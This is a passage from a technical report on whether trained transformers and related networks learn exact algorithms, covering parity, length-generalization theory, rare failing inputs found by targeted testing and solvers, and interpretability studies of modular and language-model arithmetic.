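Chiang and Cholak ran this network on random strings of up to 1,000 bits and found no errors. But the difference that decides the answer is tiny. For strings of even length n, its size is 2 tanh(c)/n², where c is a constant. With c = 1, the network gives the right answer a probability of 51.1 percent at n = 6 and about 50.00004 percent at n = 1,000.

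Both results are true because Hahn's proof limits how far the output can be from one half, while Chiang and Cholak's network is always on the correct side of one half. Rounding would eventually erase such a small difference. In theory, layer normalization can enlarge the difference to any size, because dividing by a nearly zero spread is not a smooth operation. In practice, programs add a small constant to the spread to keep the division stable, and Hahn's limit applies again.

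Chiang and Cholak trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads and the same position codes as their hand-built network, and tried many other settings, but none learned parity. When they varied a single weight in the hand-built network, the one that computes k/n, the error rose and fell rapidly around the correct value. The network is this sensitive because, in a string with 500 1s, changing that weight by 0.2 percent shifts the estimate of k by one, which marks a neighboring position and reverses the answer. Training adjusts weights in small steps that reduce the error, so it has almost no chance of finding a value that must be this precise.

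### Simulating a machine without its steps

A finite automaton, such as one that keeps a running tally for parity, has a fixed number of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next symbol. Following the rule one symbol at a time would take a transformer one layer per symbol. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can compute the same states with far fewer layers.

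They call such a solution a shortcut, meaning that it has far fewer layers than the input has symbols. A shortcut in this sense can be exactly right at the input length it was built for. So far in this report, the word has meant a procedure that fits the training distribution but not all valid inputs.

A transformer can simulate any automaton by treating each symbol as an operation that turns any state into a next state, and combining neighboring operations in pairs, as Chi and colleagues' RegularGPT did with bits. For many automata, including parity, Liu and colleagues proved that a constant number of layers is enough at any chosen length. Their construction breaks the automaton into two kinds of simple parts, counters that wrap around and memories that a symbol can reset. But an automaton that tracks the order of five objects under arbitrary swaps does not break down this way, and most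 theorists believe that no constant number of layers can simulate it at all lengths.

A one-layer transformer can compute parity by what Chi and colleagues call naive summation. Attention counts the 1s, and the feedforward layer decides whether the count is odd. An ordinary feedforward layer computes a piecewise linear function, so it needs about as many units as the largest count, unless some units compute a periodic function such as a sine.

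The procedures for parity thus have different limits:

| Procedure | Layers for n bits | What limits its length |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a tally at every 1 | n, or one layer used n times | nothing, if the step can repeat |
| Combine neighboring pairs | about log₂ n | the number of layers |
| Count the 1s, then take the remainder | 1 | the counts that the feedforward layer can classify |
| Mark position k and test whether it is odd | 2 | numerical precision and the position code |

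Liu and colleagues then tested whether training finds such solutions. They trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, including parity, using strings of 100 symbols. For each automaton, the best of 20 runs scored above 99 percent. The network had to output the state after every symbol, so each training string also supplied the answers for all its prefixes. Chiang and Cholak gave only one answer per string, which may explain why their networks failed.

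Like Chi and colleagues' transformer, the trained parity networks failed on strings with unusual numbers of 1s and on longer strings. Liu and colleagues also trained with randomly shifted positions, so that training covered every position code the network would need. This reduced errors on longer strings but did not eliminate them. The remaining errors fit the counting explanation, because shifting positions adds no new counts to the training data.

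### Short programs and length generalization

Writing weights by hand is slow, and a proof about one automaton does not help with other tasks. In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. A program can apply a function to each token separately, as a feedforward layer does. It can also let each position select earlier tokens that meet a condition and average their values, as attention does. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

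RASP can easily express some tasks that transformers struggle to learn, such as parity. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley et al., 2023) therefore defines a restricted version, RASP-L. Its programs use only small whole numbers. They can compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but they cannot do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input. The paper conjectures that a transformer trained to near-perfect performance is likely to generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and no shorter one fits the training data.

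Counting is the main example. The network receives two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and must write 2, 3, 4, 5 and a stop symbol. The program finds the two numbers and the last number written, stops if that number equals the upper limit, and otherwise adds 1. Networks whose longest training sequences had at least 60 numbers were nearly perfect at lengths up to 150, the longest tested. The longer test sequences contained no new numbers, because training sequences could start and end anywhere between 0 and 155. When all training sequences had the same length, the networks did not generalize at all. A program that stops after a fixed number of steps fits such data as well as the counting program does.

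Finding the most common symbol, sorting, and copying strings without repeated symbols also have short programs, and networks generalized on all three. To copy a string without repeats, a program looks up the symbol it wrote last and writes the one that follows it in the input. Repeated symbols make this lookup ambiguous, so the network must track its exact position. Networks failed to generalize on copying with repeats, parity, and ordinary addition, for which Zhou and colleagues found no short programs.

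They also used the conjecture to change results, which is better evidence than using it to sort known successes from known failures. In ordinary addition, the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry from the last column, as in 381 + 619 = 1000. Writing the answer starting from its last digit and labeling the columns makes a shorter program possible. Most networks trained this way on more than 40 digits solved 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries. Networks trained with the same labels but the usual digit order did not. Making long carries common in training also led to success with the usual order, as the conjecture's condition on training data suggests.

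The conjecture is hard to test because no general method can calculate the shortest program for a task, and failing to find a short program does not prove that none exists. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that a trained network's weights resemble the program.

### C-RASP and the proof for an ideal learner

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the conjecture for an idealized form of training. They extended C-RASP, a formally defined language by Yang and Chiang in which programs count the earlier positions that have some property, add or subtract counts, and compare them. For example, a program can check whether a string has more 1s than 0s with two counts and one comparison. Programs in the extended language can use position only through a repeating pattern, such as odd and even, or a fixed short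 distance, such as the previous token.

The ideal learner is given the correct answers for all inputs up to length n/2. Among the transformers that match them all, it chooses one that is nearly the simplest by a measure that includes the number of layers and the size and precision of the weights. Huang and colleagues proved that if a C-RASP program of the permitted kind solves the task, the chosen transformer will be right on all inputs up to length n once n is large enough. This is because a limit on complexity leaves only finitely many possible algorithms, and each wrong one makes an error at some length. The learner discards it once the training inputs reach that length.

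They also proved that some tasks have no such program, which Zhou and colleagues could not do. One argument divides the input into two halves of N tokens each. The number of bits that can pass from the first half to the second is at most proportional to log N, because attention by content can pass along counts and averages but not a long list of tokens in order. Copying an arbitrary string of N bits requires all N bits, so it is impossible at large N. The same argument rules out adding two N-digit numbers.

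Parity needs a different proof, since the only information needed from the first half of the string is its parity, which is a single bit. Huang and colleagues showed that no C-RASP program of the permitted kind computes parity. This is consistent with Chiang and Cholak's construction, which uses a position code that changes with the length of the string. Their network also lets every position attend to the whole string, whereas C-RASP describes transformers like GPT-2, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions.

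Huang and colleagues tested the theory on 17 languages that finite automata can recognize. They found programs for 13 and proved that none exists for the other four. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested on strings of 101 to 150 symbols generalized on the 13 languages with programs and failed on the other four. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) points out that transformers can in principle express every task in these experiments, so the failures reflect a limit on learning a solution that works for all lengths.

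The largest test so far comes from Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*. They found an efficient method for deciding whether a C-RASP program exists for a given language that a finite automaton recognizes. Small differences between languages can matter, since a program exists for strings made of the blocks ab and bbaa but not for strings made of ab and aabb. In experiments with 125 languages, transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols stayed nearly perfect on strings of up to 500 when a program existed. When none existed, accuracy usually collapsed soon after the training length.

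Yang and colleagues chose the network size and training settings that did best on the longest test strings, tried up to 1,000 random starts per language, and plotted the best successful run. The other networks failed even under these favorable conditions, which is strong evidence that their tasks are hard to learn in a way that works at all lengths. The successes show that training can find a solution, but not that a typical run will.

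The theory also leaves out how long the training inputs must be for a model to generalize to longer ones. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) gives a sufficient length for a small family of two-layer programs. This length grows roughly as T to a power proportional to K, where T is the program's precision and K its number of attention heads. For C-RASP as a whole, no procedure can calculate such a length from the size of the program.

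*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tries to resolve an apparent contradiction between theory and experiment. If strings contain at most 50 1s, a C-RASP program can compute parity by checking whether the count is 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 49. The theory therefore predicts that transformers will generalize to longer strings, but they fail to do so on this task. Zetzsche and colleagues proved that if strings contain at most k 1s, a number of training strings exponential in k is enough for generalization. For checking whether a string has more than k 1s, a polynomial number is enough, because the program needs only the number k instead of a list of cases. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that parity needs so many examples. But in their experiments, networks generalized much better on the counting tasks than on this limited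 form of parity.

### What writing out the steps changes

A transformer that writes intermediate steps runs all its layers again for each new token and can read what it has already written. Zhou and colleagues used this for parity, with a scratchpad that lists the label of each 1 in the input, followed by the running parity. All networks trained on up to 40 bits were perfect at 50 bits, as were some trained on up to 30. Extra steps can also hurt. When the task was to find the most common symbol, a scratchpad with no short program made the final answers worse than using no scratchpad.

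Computer scientists use a class of problems called TC⁰ to describe the limit on what a transformer can compute without writing intermediate steps. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input length, where each gate can compare a weighted sum of any number of inputs with a threshold. Some transformer can imitate any computer program if it writes enough intermediate steps and has room for them all.

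*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) showed that this gain shrinks if the network must also learn to handle longer inputs. The paper proved that if a C-RASP program can use a fixed vocabulary to produce the written steps for a yes-or-no problem, the problem is still in TC⁰. Most theorists believe that problems such as evaluating Boolean formulas of unlimited depth are outside TC⁰, so this result would exclude them.

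Parity is in TC⁰, so written steps can make it learnable. In Kraus and colleagues' program, the network alternates between writing E for even and O for odd, starting with E, until it has written more letters than there are 1s in the input. The last letter is the answer. For 1101, the network writes E, O, E, O, so the answer is odd. The network only has to compare two counts, so it avoids the search for the next bit, which failed in Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiments.

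To go beyond TC⁰, Kraus and colleagues let the vocabulary grow with the problem. Each memory location gets its own label, much like Ebrahimi and colleagues' matching markers. The network also records changes of value, such as "0 to 1", instead of the new values. This helps because finding the latest value at a location is hard for a transformer to learn at all lengths, but comparing how often each change has occurred is easy. They proved that, with both techniques, an ideal learner can learn to imitate any computer program on longer inputs. In their experiments, both techniques improved the results of transformers that had failed on longer problems.

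Repeating layers is another way to avoid the limit of a fixed number of steps, as in Ito and colleagues' ListOps network. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) does this for copying, parity and addition, repeating the layers more times for longer problems.

### What a proof adds to a score

The frozen GPT-2 in Lu and colleagues' study scored 100 percent on the XOR of two five-bit strings. Huang and colleagues' argument about the two halves of an input applies to this task. The second string and the answer together determine the first string, so all of the first string's bits must reach the second half. For long enough strings, that exceeds the limit on how much information can pass between the halves. A transformer of fixed size and precision that uses positions only in the permitted ways therefore cannot compute elementwise XOR at every length in this format. The perfect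 score may reflect an exact solution for five bits, but no test on five-bit strings could show that such a network has a procedure for all lengths.

A proof that a transformer can compute a function is weak evidence that a particular network has learned to compute it. For example, a one-line RASP-L program can sort a list by repeatedly writing the smallest number larger than the last one written, and one attention layer is enough to implement it. Yet in Gatmiry and colleagues' experiment, the networks that sorted with one attention layer scored perfectly at the training length but failed on longer lists.

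## Searching for inputs on which a perfect scorer fails

Gatmiry and colleagues' one-layer sorting networks failed on valid lists that random tests almost never contained. Researchers have found similar failures in networks that add, multiply, count or remember a single bit. They did this either by guessing which inputs would be hard or by having a program check every input up to a certain length.

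### What an error-free random test proves

Suppose a network gives a wrong answer on a share p of the inputs that a generator produces. A test on m random inputs from the generator finds no errors with probability (1 − p)^m, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/m. An error-free test therefore gives 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/m, or 0.03 percent for 10,000 inputs. A bound of one in a billion would require about three billion inputs.

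The bound holds only for inputs from the same generator. If the generator produces a certain input once in a billion cases, the network can get that input wrong every time and its failure rate will rise by only one billionth.

Per-bit accuracy also does not show how errors are distributed across strings. At 99.9 percent per-bit accuracy on 256-bit strings, independent errors leave 0.999^256, or about 77 percent, of the strings entirely correct. If, at the same accuracy, the errors all fall in one string in 500, with half its bits wrong, 99.8 percent of the strings are entirely correct.

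### Long carries in random sums

In binary addition, a column creates a carry if both its bits are 1 and stops an incoming carry if both are 0. If the bits differ, it passes the carry on. Two random bits differ with probability one half, so the chance that 30 given columns in a row all pass a carry on is about one in a billion.

A run of 30 columns that pass carries along affects the answer only if the column just before it creates a carry, which has a probability of one quarter. Two 100-bit numbers have 70 places where this could happen. A carry therefore travels 30 columns or more in about one random sum in 60 million, and a test of 10,000 sums has about one chance in 6,000 of including such a case. An adding machine that looked 30 columns back for carries, instead of three, would have the same flaw but almost certainly get a perfect score.

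### The Neural GPU

The Neural GPU, which Kaiser and Sutskever trained to add binary numbers, writes the whole input into a grid of cells. It then repeatedly updates all the cells at once, combining each cell with its neighbors and using the same small set of weights everywhere. The number of updates grows with the length of the input, so a carry has time to travel from one end to the other.

Kaiser and Sutskever trained the Neural GPU on numbers of up to 20 bits. In tests of addition and multiplication, it made no errors on numbers of up to 2,000 bits. An LSTM with attention got every 20-bit sum right, but only 73 percent of 25-bit sums and no 100-bit sums. The results come from the best of 729 training runs with different settings and starting weights. Many of the networks still worked at 40 or even 200 bits, but usually only a few made no errors at 2,000.

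A year later, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, trained larger Neural GPUs and extended them to decimal numbers. Their addition models correctly added more than 99 percent of random pairs of numbers much longer than those in training, with a single wrong digit counted as a failure. They then tried inputs with a special structure.

On binary sums, the models typically failed when a carry had to travel more than 20 columns. In decimal addition, most models became unreliable when a carry had to travel more than six. A decimal column passes along an incoming carry only when its digits add up to 9, which has a probability of one tenth. Random examples therefore rarely contain longer carries, so the models had little chance to learn them and random tests were unlikely to reveal the failure.

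Testing on longer random numbers barely helps to expose failures on long carries. In a thousand random sums of 20-bit numbers, the longest carry typically travels about 11 columns. In a thousand sums of 2,000-bit numbers, it travels about 19, because each additional column halves the probability that a carry gets that far. A network that lost every carry after 20 columns would usually get a perfect score on both tests. Price and colleagues trained new models, so their results do not prove that the best 2015 networks had this flaw, but those networks could easily have had it and still made no errors on random 2,000-bit sums.

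Adding long carries to the training data raised the limit on carry length without removing it. The training numbers had 20 digits, so no carry could be longer than 20. Models trained on this data usually handled carries of length 20 but not 30.

Price and colleagues also trained a decimal addition model 1,121 times, changing only the random seed, and measured the carry length at which each model began to fail more than half the time. For 94 percent of the models, this length was between 7 and 9 digits. For about 5 percent it was at least 33, and for the best model it was 112. Testing on random sums would hardly distinguish these groups, because such sums almost never contain a carry longer than nine digits. By a rough extrapolation, finding a model that could carry across 1,000 digits would take 200 million training runs.

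One kind of model trained to multiply got fewer than 1 percent of random 100-digit products wrong, but did much worse on highly symmetric numbers and on products that required long carries. It could multiply 2 by 2, but not when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. One model got 38 of the 100 products of two single digits wrong when the digits had such zeros. A random generator would produce a number with 99 leading zeros about once in 10^99 cases.

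Models trained with different random seeds failed on different zero-padded products, so averaging the outputs of several models removes these errors. Averaging does not help with long carries, because all the models failed on them. The failures on padded numbers therefore seem specific to individual training runs, while the carry failures probably come from the training data or the model design.

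### Remembering one bit

The inputs on which the Neural GPU failed were extremely rare in random data. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) studied errors that are easier to find, on a task that requires remembering a single bit. The task is named after the flip-flop, an electronic circuit that stores one bit. Strings in the flip-flop language are made of three kinds of instruction, w (write), r (read) and i (ignore), each followed by a bit. The bit after a read must equal the bit after the most recent write. In w 1 i 0 r 1 w 0 i 1 r 0, the first read returns 1 and the second returns 0.

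The transformers trained on strings of 512 tokens in which 80 percent of the instructions were ignores, with writes and reads equally common among the rest. They were then tested on new strings of the same kind, on sparse strings with very few writes, and on dense strings with many.

| Test strings | Ignore instructions | Average writes per string | Reads tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 80% | 26 | 26,508 |
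| Sparse | 98% | 3.5 | 353,875 |
| Dense | 10% | 115 | 345,781 |

On strings like those in training, the transformers made no errors, except in a few runs that had not finished learning the task. If the reads were independent, this would put the error rate below about one in 9,000. On both the sparse and dense strings, the same networks made scattered mistakes, which Liu and colleagues called attention glitches. The glitch rate depended on the starting weights and the order of the training data, and it jumped up and down even within a single training run.

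The training generator can produce every sparse and dense string, but it produces some of them very rarely. In about 8 percent of sparse strings, the first write is the only one, so the last read has to look back across the whole string. Only about one training string in 400 billion is like this.

A one-layer LSTM with 133,000 weights made no errors on the sparse and dense strings in any of 100 training runs, although it trained on one-twentieth as many examples as the study's main transformer, which had 19 million weights. The task is easier for the LSTM because it can keep the current bit in its state and replace it at each write, while a transformer has to search the whole string for the latest write at every read.

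*PaTH Attention* (2025) reports exact error rates for much smaller networks, one-layer transformers with vectors of 64 numbers. With rotary position codes, the network got 6.9 percent of reads wrong on strings like those in training, 40.3 percent on sparse strings and 0.01 percent on dense ones. Guessing would get 50 percent wrong. These networks are too small to be representative of the larger ones Liu and colleagues studied, which made no errors on their training distribution.

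### Why the lookup fails

To find the latest write, attention must score writes above everything else and the most recent write above the others. Liu and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can do this for any chosen string length, but the weights in their construction grow with the length.

Softmax attention becomes diluted on longer strings. *The UNDO Flip-Flop* (2026) gives this as the reason that transformers often fail on the task. Liu and colleagues treated it as only one of several possible causes, partly because attention that picks a single token can also go wrong.

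They analyzed this second problem in a one-layer network that marks each position with a number growing steadily along the string. The match score between a reading position i and an earlier position j then contains a term proportional to i × j. If its coefficient is positive, the most recent tokens eventually score highest, even when they are ignores, so the network misses a write far back in the string. If it is negative, an old write eventually scores higher than a newer one. Only a coefficient of exactly zero works at every length, and training is unlikely to reach it.

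*Unique Hard Attention* (2025) supports the view that recency is the difficult part. It finds that, at fixed numerical precision, ordinary attention is no more powerful than attention that breaks ties by taking the first match. No single network of this kind can find the last write in strings of every length. The paper suggests that position codes biased toward recent tokens may work well in practice because they help the network find the last write.

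### Attempts to remove the glitches

Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers to see what would reduce the errors. Adding sparse and dense strings to the training data helped most. In 6 of 25 runs with this mixture, they found no errors on any of the three kinds of string. This method makes rare cases common in training, so it works only if researchers know which rare cases matter.

Training for longer, using more data of the original kind, and enlarging the network helped much less, and sometimes improved accuracy on sparse strings while reducing it on dense ones. Dropout, which randomly switched off half of the embedding values during training, cut errors on sparse strings by about a factor of 100. Penalizing the network for spreading its attention over many tokens reduced errors about tenfold. The penalty made attention more selective, but the network sometimes selected the wrong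 write with full confidence. No change to the network or the training method reliably eliminated errors on both kinds of string.

Changing how attention handles positions has come closer. In *PaTH Attention*, the match between two tokens depends on all the tokens between them, so a new write can in principle weaken the match with earlier writes. The one-layer network with this change made no errors on ordinary or dense strings and got about one read in a million wrong on sparse ones.

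Studies also differ in what they count as solving the task. *First Passage Attention* (2026) compares several attention designs on flip-flop strings of length 256 and counts a training run as a success if at most 1 percent of its answers are wrong. By that standard, some designs succeeded in all 15 runs and others in none. Liu and colleagues counted any accuracy below 100 percent as a failure, because even rare errors would compound in an algorithm that relies on many one-bit memories.

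### Checking every input of a learned program

People chose the hard inputs for the Neural GPU and the flip-flop networks using their knowledge of where these tasks become difficult. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) automated the search in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*. They used Transformer Programs, a restricted kind of transformer in which each attention head makes a definite choice about what to read by the end of training, so a script can rewrite the trained network as Python code.

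They trained 2,160 of these networks on nine small tasks and selected the best for each. In the histogram task, the network counts how often each value in a list occurs, so [1, 5, 1, 2] becomes [2, 1, 2, 1]. In the double histogram task, it counts, for each value, how many different values occur as often as that one. In frequency ranking, it lists the values from most to least common. The last two columns of the table cover the programs they selected after changing the training data or settings for some of the tasks.

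| Task | Per-token accuracy | Exact-match accuracy | Exact match, final program | Failing input found in final program? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100% | 100% | 100% | no |
| Sorting | 100% | 100% | 100% | no |
| Reversing | 99.96% | 99.79% | 99.79% | yes |
| Brackets, one type | 99.89% | 98.60% | 98.60% | yes |
| Brackets, two types | 99.35% | 95.75% | 96.50% | yes |
| Double histogram | 98.41% | 97.45% | 100% | no |
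| Frequency ranking | 82.89% | 16.45% | 57.60% | yes |
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% | 76.30% | yes |
| Addition with position labels | 91.52% | 39.66% | 84.22% | yes |

Per-token accuracy makes some weak programs look good. The first frequency ranking program got 83 percent of tokens right but only 16 percent of whole answers. The two programs that scored perfectly at first, one for the histogram and one for sorting, were also wrong on some inputs.

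Lee and colleagues found the histogram failure with Z3, a solver that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. They translated the program into such conditions, added the condition that its answer is wrong, and used Z3 to search for an input of a given length that satisfies them all. When it found one, they ran the Python code on that input to confirm the error. If no such input exists, the program is right on every input of that length, provided the translation is accurate.

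The solver found a list of seven 4s, for which the program answered six at every position. In the code, the program counted seven correctly, but its set of possible answers ended at six because no training example had required a seven. The input had a permitted length and used permitted values. Only 6 of the 279,936 possible lists of seven values contain just one distinct value.

They then ran another histogram network of the same size on all 335,922 permitted inputs, and it failed on 42 of them. A test of 10,000 inputs drawn uniformly at random from this set would miss all 42 about 29 percent of the time. Some of the failures involved a count of six, which was already among the possible answers, so the missing label was not the only fault. All five networks retrained with more examples of large counts answered every one of the 335,922 inputs correctly.

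The same approach was much less successful for sorting. The first sorting program turned six 3s into a 1 followed by five 3s. The first retraining attempt added examples with many repeated values, which fixed such lists but increased the total number of failures. Of about 30 retrained sorting networks, one sorted all 19,530 permitted inputs correctly.

### Where verification stops

The checks were feasible because the inputs were tiny. For the double histogram, the solver took about 100 minutes on lists of six values and had not finished after eight hours on lists of seven. Lee and colleagues instead ran the program on all 279,936 lists of seven and found no errors. They did not check lists of eight, although the training data for that program included them.

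Running every input also soon becomes impractical. With six possible values, each extra position multiplies the number of lists by six, and there are 3.7 million billion lists of length 20. Checking them at a million per second would take over a century. Running every input is easy for the five-bit XOR task, which has 1,024, but impossible in practice for bit memory.

The method also requires a network that can be converted into readable code, and the conversion can change its answers. Partway through one addition run, while the network's heads could still blend several choices, the network got 90.5 percent of sums right, but the program extracted from it got 14.2 percent right. A proof about extracted code therefore does not apply to the network before its choices became definite. An ordinary transformer still blends information this way after training, so it has no equivalent program to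 check.

Even a complete check applies only to the lengths it covers. The retrained histogram network is right on every list of up to seven values, but its largest possible answer is seven, so it must fail on a list of eight 4s.

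## Looking inside the network for the algorithm

A script converted Lee and colleagues' networks into readable code, but no script can do this for an ordinary transformer. Researchers who want to know what procedure a transformer uses have to reconstruct it from the weights and the activations, which are the numbers its layers produce on a given input. This field of research is called mechanistic interpretability.

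### Attention maps, probes and interventions

An attention map shows where information could have come from, but not what the network did with it. For example, the frozen GPT-2's maps for bit XOR could not show how the network combined each pair of bits.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some quantity, such as a carry, from one of the network's internal vectors. If it succeeds on new inputs, the vector contains that quantity, though the network may not use it. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked the language model Qwen3-4B to add three ten-digit numbers and trained probes on its final layer. The probes could recover the correct digit even where the model wrote a wrong one.

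In an intervention, researchers change a value inside the network and measure the effect on the output. They can switch a component off (ablation) or replace its activations with those from another input (patching). For example, they can run a model on "226 − 68 =" but give one layer the activations it had on "21 + 17 =". If the answer moves from 158 toward 38, it depends on what that layer computed. A null result is harder to interpret because another part of the network may do the same job.

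### Addition as rotation

The best-understood case is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. Hours on a clock are added this way, with a modulus of 12.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 113. They used 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and tested on the rest. The networks soon got all the training pairs right but most of the test pairs wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, test accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

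By analyzing the weights, Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. It stores the number $a$ as the cosine and sine of $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number. The attention and feedforward layers then combine the two numbers using the identities

$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b))=\sin(wa)\cos(wb)+\cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

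On a clock face, each hour spans 30°, so 10 becomes 300° and 3 becomes 90°. Their cosines are 0.5 and 0, and their sines are −0.866 and 1. The angle-addition identities give their sum a cosine of 0.866 and a sine of 0.5, the values for 30°, or one o'clock.

The network scores each candidate answer $c$ by $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other. With a modulus of 113 and $k = 1$, the candidates next to the right answer would score 0.998, so a little noise could change the result. The network avoids this by adding the scores for five values of $k$ (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbors about −2.

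Three findings support this account. The weights connecting the feedforward layer to the output can be written as a combination of cosines and sines at these five frequencies, with a residual of less than 0.55 percent. Of the layer's 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula in the cosines and sines of a single frequency. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explains 95 percent of the variation in the network's outputs.

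The interventions are more convincing than the fit. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs clearly increased the network's loss, a measure of error that also penalizes low confidence in right answers. Removing everything else from the outputs reduced the loss by 70 percent, so the rest of the output slightly harmed performance.

Nanda and colleagues also tracked how the procedure developed during training. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, the network gradually replaced memorized answers with the rotation procedure. This change wasn't visible in accuracy on the training pairs, which was perfect almost from the start, or in test loss, which hardly moved during that period.

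A neat circle in the weights does not reliably show when a network has learned to add. Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, found that networks reached perfect test accuracy first and that their number vectors usually formed a visible circle later. Accuracy rose when the networks began to respect the symmetries of addition, such as giving the same answer to 3 + 10 as to 10 + 3.

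### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether every network that learns modular addition uses the rotation procedure, which they called the Clock. They trained two one-layer transformers, one standard and one with constant attention, which gave every token the same weight whatever the input. Both were perfect at addition modulo 59. The second network's attention map would be the same for every sum, so it would not show how the network adds.

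Constant attention cannot multiply the two numbers' cosines and sines, as the Clock requires. Zhong and colleagues found that this network averages the two points on the circle instead. They named the procedure the Pizza because it works with points inside the circle. On the clock face, 10 + 3, 0 + 1 and 6 + 7 all equal 1. The midpoints of these three pairs lie on the line through the center at 15°, and the midpoints of pairs that add up to 2 lie on the line at 30°. The network therefore has to work out which line the midpoint is on, which it can do with absolute values.

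This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The pairs (1, 7), (2, 8) and (3, 9) have different sums, but their midpoints are all at the center. The network handles these pairs by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

| Measurement | Standard attention (Clock) | Constant attention (Pizza) |
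|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 100% | 91.4% |
| Similarity of the output's response to changes in either number (1 = identical) | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Independence of confidence from the gap between the numbers (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.17 |

The last two rows follow from the geometry. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two vectors, so a small change to either vector has the same effect, and its confidence drops when the numbers are far apart on the circle. When Zhong and colleagues varied how much the attention could depend on the input, networks switched fairly sharply from one procedure to the other. Only about a third of their perfectly accurate one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the study of those networks' procedures for later work.

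Two later papers dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are really different. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe both as versions of one method related to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how remainders can identify a number. For instance, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each frequency similarly narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the right answer is the one that all the groups share. The groups are only approximate because a prime modulus such as 59 has no factors other than 1 and itself.

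In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues trained hundreds of new networks and reanalyzed the originals Zhong and colleagues had released. In both designs, the inputs to the feedforward neurons formed the same disc, the shape associated with the Pizza. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

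Part of this disagreement is about how much detail a description of an algorithm should include, as with Marr's cash register. Two programs can both add columns and carry, yet store the digits differently. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also dispute a fact about specific networks. This dispute exists although the networks have one layer, public weights and only 3,481 possible inputs, so reading a procedure from weights is evidently difficult even under ideal conditions.

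An analysis can also miss a simple procedure by looking for the wrong pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that modular multiplication has a simple structure in coordinates that turn multiplication into addition, although it had seemed to need every frequency and to have no clear structure. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5. A network can therefore multiply by adding exponents on a circle.

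### Arithmetic in language models

Small networks trained only on modular addition may be a poor guide to language models, which learn arithmetic from text along with everything else. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four pretrained models, mainly Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. They used two-number problems such as 226 − 68, where each number and the answer are single tokens, and kept only those the model solved.

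Patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position. The feedforward layers in the second half of the model then produce the answer. Consistent with this, probes could read the answer at the last position only from layer 16 onward. About 200 neurons (1.5 percent) in each of these layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a remainder, a digit pattern or the size of one of the inputs. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, a second those of numbers ending in 8, and a third those of numbers from 155 to 165. Each raises the scores of many numbers, but only 158 is raised by all three. Nikankin and colleagues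 called this a "bag of heuristics" and assigned 91 percent of the important neurons to such types.

They tested the account by switching off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on problems that fit the type fell by an average of 29 points, from 95 percent, and it fell less on other problems. On problems the model got wrong, the relevant neurons' combined push toward the right answer was weaker, even though there were slightly more of them.

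Llama's method resembles the one that McCracken and colleagues describe, in which several partial rules overlap at the right answer. But the networks trained on modular addition are right on every pair, while Llama's rules don't cover some inputs. By this report's definition, those networks have learned the algorithm and Llama has not.

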